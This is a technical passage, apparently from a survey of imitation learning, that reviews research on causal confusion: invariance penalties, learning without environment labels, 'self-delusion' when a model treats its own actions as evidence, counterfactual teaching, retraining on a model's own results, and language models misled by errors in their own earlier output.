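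Early frames show only the differences present at the start of an episode. If the lighting changed later, and only in the expert's recordings, the discriminator could still use that change. Żołna and colleagues note that constraining sets still help when they capture only some kinds of irrelevant features.

### An invariance penalty on the discriminator

*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) adds IRMv1's penalty to the discriminator's loss. The environments can be different experts or different stages of the imitator's training. The second option is available when the imitator learns from a stored buffer of its past attempts, since earlier versions of the policy produced some of them.

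With 10 demonstrations per robot and a buffer of past attempts, the average rewards were:

| | Expert | No penalty | Another gradient penalty | IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,304 | 2,163 | 3,292 | 4,291 |
| Half Cheetah | 9,019 | 942 | 1,983 | 2,353 |
| Hopper | 1,710 | 3,080 | 2,819 | 3,316 |
| Walker | 3,985 | 3,129 | 3,076 | 3,705 |

The IRMv1 penalty scored highest on every robot, but the standard deviations are around 1,000 or more on all except Half Cheetah. With a learning algorithm that does not reuse old attempts, the other penalty scored much higher on Half Cheetah, 4,118 against 2,788.

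A second experiment tested the method on ten experts who each moved a point towards a goal by way of a different intermediate stop. Ovinnikov and Buhmann report a consistent benefit from the penalty. But they tried four penalty strengths in each of eight set-ups, and the penalised version beat the unpenalised one in 16 of the 32 comparisons. Choosing the best of the four strengths for each set-up makes the penalty look better than it is.

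It is also unclear whether the gains on the robots come from invariance. Ovinnikov and Buhmann say that the method needs no explicit environment labels. But if a discriminator fits a single pooled dataset as well as possible, its derivative is zero whatever features it uses, so the penalty can single out unstable features only if training computes it separately on data from different sources. Otherwise, the penalty may help by restraining an overconfident discriminator, which other gradient penalties also do.

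The later paper *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) relaxes the requirement that all experts follow one rule. The experts may have different habits as long as they share a goal, and the method looks for the reward they have in common. In its simplest version, the penalty for each expert is the squared difference between the average features of that expert's trajectories and those of the policy that the learned reward produces. If some experts go left around an obstacle and others go right, no single policy can match all their averages for "went left", so the penalty discourages using that feature in the reward.

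In a grid world, three groups of experts took different paths to the same corner, and one path dominated the data. Ordinary training overfitted to the demonstrations, while the penalised reward reflected all three paths. Ovinnikov and colleagues also used the learned rewards to train new policies on simulated robots after changing the robot's weight or the floor's friction, and the penalty generally improved performance. They created the "different experts" for the robot experiments by adding random noise to one expert's actions, so those experiments don't test experts with different preferences. They also reported the three best penalty strengths for each robot.

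### Learning without environment labels

Conditions often change gradually while people collect demonstrations, so there may be no natural way to divide the data into environments. Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, uses the order of the recordings instead. The encoder learns features that are useful for the task but whose sequence looks as if the conditions never changed. A detector tests this in three steps:

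1. For each new example, measure the distance from its features to the most similar example so far.
2. Rank this distance among the corresponding distances for the earlier examples. If nothing is changing, every rank is equally likely.
3. Let an imaginary gambler bet that the ranks are not equally likely. The gambler's capital tends to stay small if conditions are stable and grows quickly if they change.

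The training loss is the usual error plus a multiple of the gambler's average capital. When the link between features and labels may be changing, the detector compares only examples with the same label. On a version of Colored MNIST where colour became less reliable halfway through the data, the method did about as well as IRM, which was given the change point.

The imitation experiment used 300 demonstrations of a simulated robot placing a red block in a bowl. The colours of the table and bowl changed slightly after every 100 demonstrations, always within shades of blue and green. In the test, both were much greener. An ordinary clone was nearly perfect in the training environments but did much worse in the test, whereas the new method remained reliable. Majumdar applied the penalty only to the network that chose where to put the block. The penalty was unnecessary for the network that located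 the block, because the block was always the same red.

Majumdar describes three ways the method can fail. First, the training data may not vary in the way that matters. Here the table never contained any red, so a policy could pass the detector and still fail on a red table. Second, the features may pass this detector but not a better one. Third, there may be no useful features with a stable distribution, even though a stable rule exists. For instance, if the demonstrators gradually moved the bowl across the table, its position would reveal the order of the recordings, and the penalty would discourage the policy from using it. IRM is the better choice in such cases.

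The method is also sensitive to its settings. When Majumdar varied them on a simple two-dimensional task, test accuracy ranged from 51% to 72%. On this task, the best stable rule is right 75% of the time and random guessing is right 50% of the time.

Another way to avoid needing environment labels is to generate the variation. In *Invariant Representation Learning for Generalizable Imitation*, Jabri, Papadakis and colleagues split each observation into a state and a noise part. They then search for small changes to the noise that most alter the encoded state, and train the encoder to ignore them. In three simulated control tasks and BeamRider, this worked better than two methods that had access to environment labels. The method still assumes that the causal features are the same in every environment.

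### Creating the variation that robot data lack

An invariance method needs some overlap between environments. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on two datasets that had none, since each paired one instruction with its own viewpoint. Treating the datasets as environments would not have helped, because a penalty would have had no changing relationship between viewpoint and action to detect.

Xing and colleagues added demonstrations of a third task, filmed from both viewpoints. The robot's success when task and viewpoint were swapped rose from 20% to 75%, and it stopped performing the task originally filmed from that viewpoint instead. Generating artificial images of each original task from the other viewpoint raised success only to 55%. In a simulation, increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 reduced success on new combinations to zero, because each task had its own viewpoint.

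In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) create the overlap artificially and also train for invariance. They alter recorded clips by changing the viewpoint, background, camera or image quality. A task encoder learns to give similar outputs for the same clip under different alterations, and a domain encoder learns to give similar outputs for different clips under the same alteration. A penalty discourages correlations between the two encoders' outputs. The robot policy then learns to predict the task encoder's outputs for the next few frames and uses this prediction to choose its actions.

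They tested the policy in simulation after swapping the viewpoints of two groups of tasks:

| | Success at the requested task | Tendency to do the viewpoint's task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 0 | 0.73 |
| Predicting the future with an ordinary video encoder | 0 | 0.65 |
| Full method | 0.58 | 0.05 |

The second row used the same altered data as the full method, so neither the extra data nor predicting the future explains the improvement. On a real robot, the success rate rose from 29.7% to 80.2%. A version that predicted the task encoder's output for the present instead of the future reached 83.3%, which suggests that most of the improvement there came from invariance.

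On LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of visual changes, the method averaged 69.1%, against 57.7% for the best rival, OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA-OFT did better on the unaltered tasks, with 95.3% against 81.6%, and also when only the background or lighting changed. But it is a different model, so a fairer comparison is ordinary cloning with the new method's architecture and altered data. That scored 82.0% on the unaltered tasks and 38.2% under the visual changes, so training for invariance gained 30.9 points under the changes and lost only 0.4 on the unaltered tasks. Kim and colleagues still warn that too much invariance can remove useful information, since a background may be irrelevant in one task and matter in another. Their alterations also don't cover differences in demonstrators' style. Because engineers choose the alterations, the method removes correlates they already consider irrelevant, whereas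 IRM is meant to discover which correlates are unreliable.

### What invariance cannot remove

Invariance methods can remove a correlate only if its relationship with the expert's action varies in the training data, and for some of the correlates behind causal misidentification, it may not. An expert who drives smoothly will usually repeat the previous action in every city, so a copycat policy can be about equally accurate in all the recordings. Adding cities would not reveal the problem, because an expert is in control in all of them. The engineer needs data in which the relationship changes, such as the imitator's own attempts or demonstrations that start from random states.

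Invariance also cannot supply information that the imitator never receives. Suppose ten cities all produce drone footage like that of the highway, where the camera misses the tail light and the driver seems to accelerate at random. The probability of accelerating is then ½ in every city, whatever the drone records, so the cloned rule is invariant but earns only half the driver's reward.

Suppose the hidden variable U is 1 in 20% of cases in one city and 80% in another. Drivers in both cities follow the same rule: they accelerate whenever U is 0, which is 80% of the time in the first city and 20% in the second. No feature of the footage predicts the action in the same way in both cities. Adding environments does not change whether the expert's performance is imitable, because that depends on the causal graph and the imitator's inputs.

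A recorded clue to the missing variable can help, as when wheel slip indicates the road grip that a driver is adjusting to. But Bo and Ghassami point out that a policy relying on such a clue may predict the expert's actions very well in training and then fail when the sensor or the hidden conditions change. If the clue's reliability varies between training environments, an invariance penalty will tend to make the policy ignore it. The policy is then less likely to be misled by a faulty sensor, but it may have no information about grip.

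## Self-delusion: treating one's own actions as evidence

A model can also make false inferences from its own behaviour. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who have heard a forecast of ice and slow down even where the ice is invisible. A self-driving car trained on recordings of these drivers never receives the forecast. It can correctly learn that, in the recordings, fast driving means the road is not icy. But inferring from its own speed that there is no ice is unjustified, because it chose that speed without knowing about the ice.

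Self-delusion is a model's false inference about a hidden variable from actions it generated itself. The reasoning behind this idea goes back to *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2010). They imagine a statistician who observes the first value of a time series, updates a model of the source, and draws a simulated second value from that model. The simulated value reveals nothing new about the source. If the source then uses it to produce a third value, that third value is informative, but interpreting it requires knowing the second. The statistician must therefore keep the simulated value as an input without counting it as evidence, which amounts to treating it as an intervention.

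### The prize and the frog

The smallest example from Ortega and colleagues has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew. Let θ be the box with the prize, and let a be the box that someone opens.

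Every box the expert opened contained the prize, so the model learns that P(prize | a) = 1 for both boxes, which is correct when the expert chooses the box.

Now the model has to choose. It can't see θ, so it copies the expert's proportions and picks each box with probability ½. Suppose it picks box 1. If it conditions on its own pick, it gets

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

and predicts the prize with certainty. It would have been just as certain after picking box 2. If it treats the pick as an intervention, the location of the prize keeps its original probabilities:

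P(prize | do(a = 1)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a = 1) P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

If the model observed θ, the two calculations would give the same result. The answer also depends on the causal order. If someone put the prize in whichever box the player had already picked, it would be correct to be certain that the prize is in that box.

### One pull of a five-armed bandit

In a longer task, a false inference also affects later choices. Ortega and colleagues show this with a bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among arms with unknown chances of giving a reward. Their bandit has five arms. The best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75, and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. The model's input includes the pulls and rewards but not which arm is best.

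Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.2 for each arm, pulls arm 3 and gets nothing.

| | If arm 3 is best | If a given other arm is best |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the expert pulls arm 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chance that arm 3 pays nothing | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Product with the expert's chance | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Product without the expert's chance | 0.050 | 0.150 |

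Conditioning on the pull uses all three factors, so the new probability that arm 3 is best is

0.030 / (0.030 + 4 × 0.015) = 0.33

Intervening leaves out the expert's chance of pulling arm 3, which gives

0.050 / (0.050 + 4 × 0.150) = 0.08

When the model conditions on its own failed pull of arm 3, it treats the result as evidence *for* arm 3 being the best. This would be right if the expert had made the pull, because the expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other given arm. But the model chose arm 3 at random, so its choice isn't evidence about which arm is best.

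The model then imitates an expert who favours each arm with these probabilities. Its chance of pulling arm 3 again is 0.27 after conditioning and 0.14 after intervening.

If the model conditions on its own pulls, each pull raises the probability it gives to that arm, whatever the result. The pull multiplies the arm's odds, relative to any other arm, by 6, and a missing reward divides them by only 3. After five failures in a row on arm 3, the model would give that arm a probability of 0.89. If it treated its pulls as interventions, the probability would be about 0.001.

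Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method, with arm 1 as the best arm. Under conditioning, the agent chose arm 3 on 19 pulls in one run and arm 2 on 14 pulls in another, and settled on arm 1 in the third. Under intervention, the agent tried at least four arms in every run and chose arm 1 on at least four of the last five pulls.

The printed runs are more repetitive than expected from the stated probabilities. Even an expert who is certain of the best arm pulls it only 60% of the time, so a run of 18 identical pulls, like the first example, should happen about once in 10,000 attempts. Those runs probably used different settings. But Vuorio and colleagues simulated the bandit with the stated probabilities and also found that conditioning led to repetition and to much worse choices than the expert's.

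Ortega and Braun's remedy is the Bayesian control rule. The agent keeps a probability for each hypothesis about the environment and updates it only when an observation arrives. To act, it draws a hypothesis at random according to these probabilities and does what the expert for that hypothesis would do. In bandit problems this is known as Thompson sampling. Ortega and Braun prove that, under certain conditions, the agent's behaviour converges to the right expert's. The behaviour can fail to converge if the agent never reaches the situations in which two hypotheses make different predictions.

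### When the observations are strong enough

A false belief can correct itself if the rewards are informative enough. Suppose arm 1 is best but the model is almost certain that arm 3 is. It then pulls arm 3 60% of the time and arm 1 10% of the time. If it conditions on its actions, each pull changes the log-odds of arm 3 against arm 1 by an average of

- (0.6 − 0.1) × ln 6 = +0.90 from the actions
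- −(0.6 + 0.1) × 0.5 × ln 3 = −0.38 from the rewards

The false belief therefore grows stronger. If the arms paid out with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the rewards would contribute −0.7 × 0.8 × ln 9 = −1.23, and the model would eventually abandon arm 3.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) simulated a similar bandit for 2,000 pulls and found equally sharp changes as they varied how often the expert made mistakes and how often the feedback was wrong. A policy that conditioned on its own actions matched the expert at some settings, but at others close by it repeated its first arm indefinitely and succeeded one time in five, no better than chance. A policy that treated its actions as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

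Conditioning worked over a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes, because the expert's choices were then weaker evidence about the best arm. Similarly, Vuorio and colleagues found that conditioning performed as well as the expert only if the expert's choices were noisier than the environment's responses.

If the observations reveal most of what the expert knew, conditioning and intervening give nearly the same predictions. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect self-delusion to have little effect on many practical applications.

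### Asking the expert about the model's own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train a model that treats its past actions as interventions. They call it counterfactual teaching, and it requires an expert who is available during training:

1. Draw a task at random, such as which arm is best, and reveal it to the expert but not to the model.
2. Have the model predict the expert's next action and draw its own action from that prediction.
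3. Ask the expert what it would have done at this point, and train the model to give that answer a higher probability.
4. Discard the expert's answer, let the environment respond to the model's action, and continue from there.

The model learns to predict the observations in the usual way.

This works because the model didn't know the best arm, so it was equally likely to pull arm 3 first whichever arm was best. In the training runs where it first pulled arm 3 and got nothing, only the missing reward is evidence about which arm is best. Arm 3 is the best arm in 8% of these runs, so the expert recommends it in 14% of them, the same probability that intervening gave above.

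In recordings where the *expert* first pulled arm 3 and got nothing, arm 3 is the best arm 33% of the time, and the expert pulls it again 27% of the time. A model cloned from the recordings learns to pull it again 27% of the time, however many recordings it has.

The general argument is the same. In the runs that counterfactual teaching produces, the probability of each hidden value θ after a given history is proportional to

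P(θ) × Π P(oₜ | θ, earlier actions and observations)

where oₜ is the observation at step t. The probability of the model's own action at each step does not depend on θ, so it cancels.

DAgger also has the expert label the states that the imitator reaches, but it does so to correct errors that lead into unfamiliar states. This correction matters less as the imitator gets better at predicting the expert. Ortega and colleagues point out that self-delusion remains even if the prediction is perfect.

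Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert here. If the expert pulled arm 1 in a recording and the model pulls arm 3, the recording does not show what reward arm 3 would have given. Training could switch to another recording that starts with arm 3, but arm 3 is the best arm in 60% of those recordings instead of 20%. The switch would restore the link between action and hidden variable that the procedure has to remove, even if the dataset contained every possible sequence. Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about the confounder.

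### Inferring what the expert knew

Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings can be enough under strong assumptions. The hidden variable must stay fixed throughout each recording, and each recording must be infinitely long and contain every combination of state and action infinitely often. One can then infer from each recording how its environment responds and what its expert does. When the imitator acts, it compares the responses it gets with those in each recording and gives more weight to experts whose environments respond the same way. It does not count its own choice of actions as evidence in this comparison.

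The prize-or-frog recordings fail this condition, since the expert never opens the wrong box. Few real experts make every possible mistake, so the practical version of the method lets the imitator explore the environment. It has two parts, which train alternately:

- An encoder network reads what has happened so far and estimates the hidden variable. It learns by helping another network to predict the next state. The exploring policy can't see the hidden variable, so its actions contain no independent clue to it, and the encoder has to rely on how the environment responds.
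- The encoder then estimates the hidden variable for each expert recording, and a policy learns by ordinary cloning with this estimate as an extra input.

Once in use, the imitator updates its estimate after every step and acts on the latest one. The method needs neither a reward nor an expert to consult.

On the five-armed bandit, it learned to act almost exactly like the ideal interventional policy. A cloned recurrent network, which could remember past pulls and rewards, matched the conditional policy just as closely and performed much worse.

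Vuorio and colleagues also tested the method on a lunar lander with two controls that might be swapped, HalfCheetah with an unknown target speed, and the simulated ant with an unknown goal. It clearly beat plain cloning on all three. It matched DAgger on the first two and came close on the ant, although DAgger could consult the expert. The ant sometimes sets off in the wrong direction before locating the goal, and DAgger's expert can show it how to recover.

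These tests favour the method in some ways. The team deliberately made the environments noisy enough for self-delusion to occur. They also generated new expert demonstrations throughout training, so the results don't show how well the method would work with a small dataset. The hidden variable never changed within an episode, whereas on a real drive the ice might cover only part of the road.

### Learning from practice

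In their work on unobserved contexts, Swamy and colleagues study which imitation methods can eventually match an expert who knows something the imitator has to find out. They compare average reward per step in very long episodes, so a few early mistakes don't count if the imitator recovers.

For methods that train on the imitator's own behaviour, such as DAgger, the long-run gap from the expert is at most εH. Here ε is the error that remains late in the episode, and H measures how much reward the imitator can lose while recovering from one mistake. If the imitator eventually identifies the hidden context, ε goes to zero and so does the gap. The corresponding bound for cloning adds up the errors from every step, including the early ones. Swamy and colleagues prove that in some problems the clone's early mistakes reduce its reward for the rest of the episode.

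They tested this on HalfCheetah with a hidden target speed and on an ant whose target speed was revealed only at step 200. Giving a cloned policy the last five steps of history lowered its reward on both. DAgger showed no such sharp decline, and with history it eventually predicted the expert's actions better than without it. The comparison used four training runs for each method.

The theory also covers adversarial imitation, which requires interacting with the environment but not querying the expert. In Vuorio and colleagues' experiments, it did better than plain cloning on the lunar lander but worse on the other two tasks. On the bandit, it never converged to the expert's behaviour. The bandit expert chooses partly at random, but an imitator can always maximise the discriminator's reward by choosing a single action every time.

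### Retraining on the model's own results

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) study a remedy that needs no expert after the initial training in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. The model acts, the environment responds, and the model trains on the resulting sequences. In the prize-or-frog game, about half of the model's picks would reveal a frog, so the retrained model would predict the prize with probability ½. Douglas and colleagues prove that this works in general, because the model chose the actions in the new data without seeing the hidden variable. The environment must draw a new value for the hidden variable each time, but nobody has to reveal it.

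One experiment on self-delusion used a simulated padlock that opens when 15 switches are in the right positions. Ten of the positions were the same in every game and five changed at random. The experts in the training data knew the whole code and never needed a second attempt. A model trained on their games therefore learned that the lock opens once the player has finished flipping the last switches. When it played by itself, it predicted that the lock would open after it flipped switches whose correct positions it didn't know.

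Douglas and colleagues measured the delusion as the divergence between the model's predicted chance of success and the correct one. Retraining reduced this divergence from 1.39 to 0.18. But the share of locks the model opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so learning that its guesses often fail did little to improve them. A model trained only on random play opened 0.05%, which shows how much the first model had learned about the fixed part of the code from expert games.

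The same work describes a related fault, predictor-policy incoherence, in which the hidden variable is the policy that will choose the *future* actions. It affects models that generate actions by predicting what a player who went on to win would have done.

Suppose a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds win for certain, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. If the training data come from players who choose at random, a first diamond leads to a win in only a quarter of games. Among the winners, the share who started with a diamond is

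(½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = ⅓

A model asked to play like a winner therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. But when it does, it then chooses two more diamonds and wins, because every winner who started with a diamond did the same. Its first choice reflects the random players' later mistakes, which it would not make itself.

Retraining on its own winning games gradually corrects this. The odds of starting with a diamond double with each retraining, so the probability rises from ⅓ to ½, then ⅔, then ⅘. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to an optimal policy, provided the original players took each available action at least some of the time.

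They also trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and asked it to play like a winner against a random opponent. Two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Their measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily, but the theorem guarantees a fall only in the limit.

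### Language models reading their own text

Every word a language model writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next word. The people who wrote its training data often knew things that the text doesn't state, so their words were evidence about those things. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". An author's name in a human text is usually correct, so the model is likely to continue as if Maxwell were the author.

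Suppose a user writes the first and third words of a text and the model writes the second. According to Ortega and colleagues, the model should predict the fourth word from P(x₄ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃), but training on recorded text teaches it P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃). Since either party might write any word, the model has to learn to treat each word as an observation if the user wrote it and as an action if the model wrote it. Even with only two possible words, that makes 4³ = 64 three-word histories instead of 2³ = 8.

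Ortega and colleagues also warn that adding a model's own text to its training data would only confirm its delusions. Retraining helped in the padlock game because the environment showed whether each attempt had worked. A model retrained on its own unchecked guess about Maxwell gets no such correction.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's earlier errors affect its later output. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The team replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then checked whether the model updated the total correctly at turn 100. They counted an update as correct even if the previous total was wrong, so an earlier error did not automatically make later updates count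 as wrong.

The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models became. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history of the same length, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the errors push the model towards a personality that makes errors. That would fit the pattern of self-delusion, with the writer's competence as the hidden variable. Someone who has made many mistakes will probably make more, but the answers in a model's history don't change its ability to add.

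The difficulty of each step seems to matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models from the same Qwen3 family could maintain a counter over many turns, where each step only required adding 1.

Models also correct errors less often in their own output than in text from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) put identical errors in both and measured the gap, which it calls a "blind spot", at 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average across fourteen open models was 64.5%, and adding "Wait" after the error cut this by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). So the models could often recognise the error but did not correct it. This is weaker evidence for self-delusion, because a model may also fail to correct itself if its training text rarely showed writers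 doing so.

A more direct test is to insert a claim into a model's reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment on 240 partly finished chains of reasoning about moves on a grid. Adding one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct shifted its preference towards that move. Comparison with a neutral control sentence of similar form indicated that the content of the claim caused most of the shift. The effect was weaker later in the reasoning. Relying on one's own earlier reasoning is often sensible, since it may record a calculation, but here no calculation supported the claim.

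### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning trains a model on sequences that contain its own actions and their results, so in principle it should weaken self-delusion in the same way as retraining. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected by earlier errors, even when every previous answer was wrong. But these models did not see their reasoning from earlier turns, and the reasoning they produced did not refer to earlier answers. Removing the history helped ordinary models too, so the training may not be the only reason the Qwen3 models were unaffected. Asking models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

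Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested language models on bandits with ten arms. They gave the models a history of random pulls, with one pull repeated up to 100 times, and showed the reward for each. The smallest model, Gemma2 2B, chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter version did so 14% of the time, but it tended to stick with the best arm it had tried and leave others untested. Schmied and colleagues attribute the bias towards frequent actions to training on recorded text. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning and rewards made them explore more, though still less than they should have.

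Training on bandits can also make early commitment worse. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that trained models lost less reward overall than the original model but more often permanently stopped choosing the best arm. Within an episode, they tended to choose it either almost always or very rarely. Greedy choice alone could produce this pattern, even in a player that doesn't treat its own choices as evidence, because always picking the arm with the best record can mean abandoning the best arm after a few unlucky pulls.

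## Are observational confounding and self-delusion separate problems?

In a one-sentence footnote, Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion "unrelated" to the problem that arises from observational confounding. As examples of that problem, they cite Arjovsky and colleagues' paper on invariant risk minimisation, the grass-sand report by Déletang and colleagues, and Żołna and colleagues' paper on adversarial imitation. They give no argument, but they knew this work well, since six of them had worked on the grass-sand report and two had co-written the paper with Żołna.

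Later authors see a closer connection. Douglas and colleagues state that Zhang and colleagues, who devised the highway example with the unseen tail light, had already described "the same problem". Shao attributes self-delusion to latent variables and treats it and the brake-light problem as special cases of hidden confounding. Vuorio and colleagues, by contrast, count self-delusion as a kind of confounded imitation but treat the brake-light problem as separate, because there the imitator observes the full state.

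Part of the disagreement is about terms. In all three works that the footnote cites, the learner's inputs contain what it needs, such as the shape of the digit or the position of the pill, but it may rely on something else. In the highway example, the input lacks something the expert used. Ortega and colleagues cite neither Zhang and colleagues nor de Haan and colleagues, who introduced the brake-light example. The footnote therefore contrasts self-delusion with reliance on correlates, while Douglas and colleagues compare it with a missing covariate, so both could be right.

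### The case for separating them

Although Ortega and colleagues do not defend the footnote, the rest of their report suggests an argument with three premises:

- A model can delude itself even if it predicts the expert perfectly.
- The error appears only when the model's own output becomes part of its input.
- Treating that output as an intervention removes the error.

The premise that perfect prediction does not prevent self-delusion is true, but the same holds for much of observational confounding. The highway clone reproduces the driver's recorded probabilities exactly and still earns half the reward. The cloned drone policy steers badly because it uses the slope that best predicts the recorded actions. So the premise separates self-delusion only from cases like the brake light, where a model with enough varied data would learn to ignore the misleading input.

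The premise about feedback separates the problems more clearly. The highway example has a single action, so the clone never receives the result of an earlier one. A Colored MNIST network takes no actions, yet it can still rely on colour.

Self-delusion doesn't strictly need the model's own output. Suppose the model watches a stranger pick one of two boxes without knowing which holds the prize. The model learned from experts who always knew, so it predicts with certainty that the prize is in the chosen box, and it is wrong half the time. The prediction fails because the stranger didn't know where the prize was, and it would fail for the same reason if the model had picked the box without knowing.

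On this view, the model has learned a relationship that holds when informed people choose, and it applies that relationship to choices made without their information. Agent A in the grass-sand maze makes a similar mistake when somebody moves the pill. The model's own actions are a special case mainly because the system records which actions are the model's. An engineer can therefore correct for them without knowing how else conditions have changed.

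Treating the pick as an intervention removes the false forecast, but the calculation is ordinary adjustment for a confounder. It averages over θ, the location of the prize, instead of inferring θ from a, the box somebody opens. Déletang and colleagues averaged over the type of floor in the same way when they calculated the effect of moving the pill.

Ortega and colleagues call θ a confounder and conclude that a model can safely condition on its own actions if the sequence has no latent confounders.

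Observational confounding and self-delusion differ in whether the model predicts the action or conditions on it. In the drone example, the model predicts an action from a state, and it learns P(a | s) when it needs P(a | do(s)). A self-deluding model predicts the next observation from an action, and it learns P(o | a) when it needs P(o | do(a)). The problems are related, since each error comes from a confounder that the model fails to account for, but they could still be separate in practice if a fix for one does nothing for the other.

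### Trying each remedy on the other problem

Invariance across environments is the main remedy for unreliable correlates. Suppose an engineer has two sets of prize-or-frog recordings. The prize is in box 1 half the time in one set and 90% of the time in the other. The expert always knows where it is, so

P(prize | a) = 1

for both boxes in both sets. A model that always predicts the prize has no error in either environment, and an invariance penalty has nothing to detect.

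When the model makes its own picks and conditions on them, it wrongly predicts a win every time in both settings. If it copies the expert's proportions, it wins half the time in the first setting and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time in the second.

The two environments differ in where the prize is, but an informed expert chooses in both, so the engineer needs an environment with a different kind of chooser. Suppose a third set of recordings comes from somebody who picks at random, with the prize equally likely to be in either box. The chosen box then contains the prize only half the time, so an invariance test can detect that the link between the choice and the prize's location is unreliable.

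That still doesn't produce the right forecast, because no rule based on the choice alone is correct for both the expert and the random chooser. One solution is to add an input that records who chose. The model can then learn to predict the prize with probability 1 after an expert's choice and ½ after a random one, and the engineer can label the model's own picks as random. This is close to Ortega and colleagues' suggestion to treat a symbol x and its intervened version do(x) as entirely different symbols.

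Another remedy for correlates is to hide them. A driving policy that can't see the dashboard can't follow the brake light. But hiding the model's past actions doesn't work in the five-armed bandit, where the expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time. A reward is informative only if the model knows which arm produced it. In recordings that omit the pulls, every reward has the same probability,

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55

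whichever arm is best. A clone that sees only the rewards would therefore go on choosing at random and pull the best arm 20% of the time. A model that keeps its pulls as inputs but treats them as interventions approaches the expert's 60%.

The remedy for self-delusion also fails to fix observational confounding. Ortega and colleagues' rule is to intervene on actions and condition on observations. The floor in the grass-sand maze is an observation, so the rule does not change agent A's reliance on it. If somebody moves the pill to the left on a grass floor, an agent that goes right on grass will still go right, even if it treats each of its steps up the corridor as an intervention. On the highway, treating the clone's acceleration as an intervention changes neither the action nor the reward.

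Some training procedures address both problems. Swamy and colleagues' work on unobserved contexts points out that Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual teaching, with logarithmic loss, is equivalent to FORWARD, an algorithm Ross and Bagnell published in 2010 to deal with the unfamiliar situations that an imitator's mistakes lead to. In both procedures, the expert says what to do in situations that the imitator's actions produced. This can also correct a policy that follows the brake light, because once the imitator is driving, the light no longer reflects the expert driver's reasons for braking.

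But problems with the same remedy can have different causes. Vuorio and colleagues observe that DAgger, which also consults the expert, solves both the confusion over the hidden variable and the drift into unfamiliar states. They call these problems qualitatively different, since the drift occurs even when nothing is hidden. And expert advice would not help agent A in its training mazes, because the expert and an agent that follows the floor always do the same thing there.

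### Lost reward and false forecasts

The prize-or-frog game combines two errors. The imitator wins only half the time, and it predicts that it will win every time. Treating its picks as interventions corrects the prediction but doesn't help it win, because it still has no information about where the prize is.

The lost reward is the problem Zhang and colleagues analysed. The path a ← θ → prize runs through θ, which the imitator doesn't observe, so no choice of inputs can block it. By their criterion, the expert's performance is not imitable, as in the highway example.

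An example from Douglas and colleagues shows the difference between the two errors. An expert trader can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and buys or sells accordingly. The recordings contain only the trade and the profit that always follows. A model trained on them has no information about which way the stock will go, so it buys or sells at random and loses money half the time. It also predicts a profit after every trade, including its own. Douglas and colleagues present the random trading as one consequence of the missing information. They say that confounding emerges when the model simulates the trader and its own trade is no longer evidence about the stock.

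Their statement that Zhang and colleagues described the same problem is therefore right about the lost reward but not about the false forecast, because in the highway example the reward is unrecorded and the imitator never predicts it. If the drone recorded the reward, the false forecast would appear there too. The driver earns 1 in every recorded case, so a model would learn to expect 1 after any action, but its own actions would earn 1 only half the time.

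Correcting the forecast can have little effect on the reward even when the model gets many attempts, as in Douglas and colleagues' padlock game.

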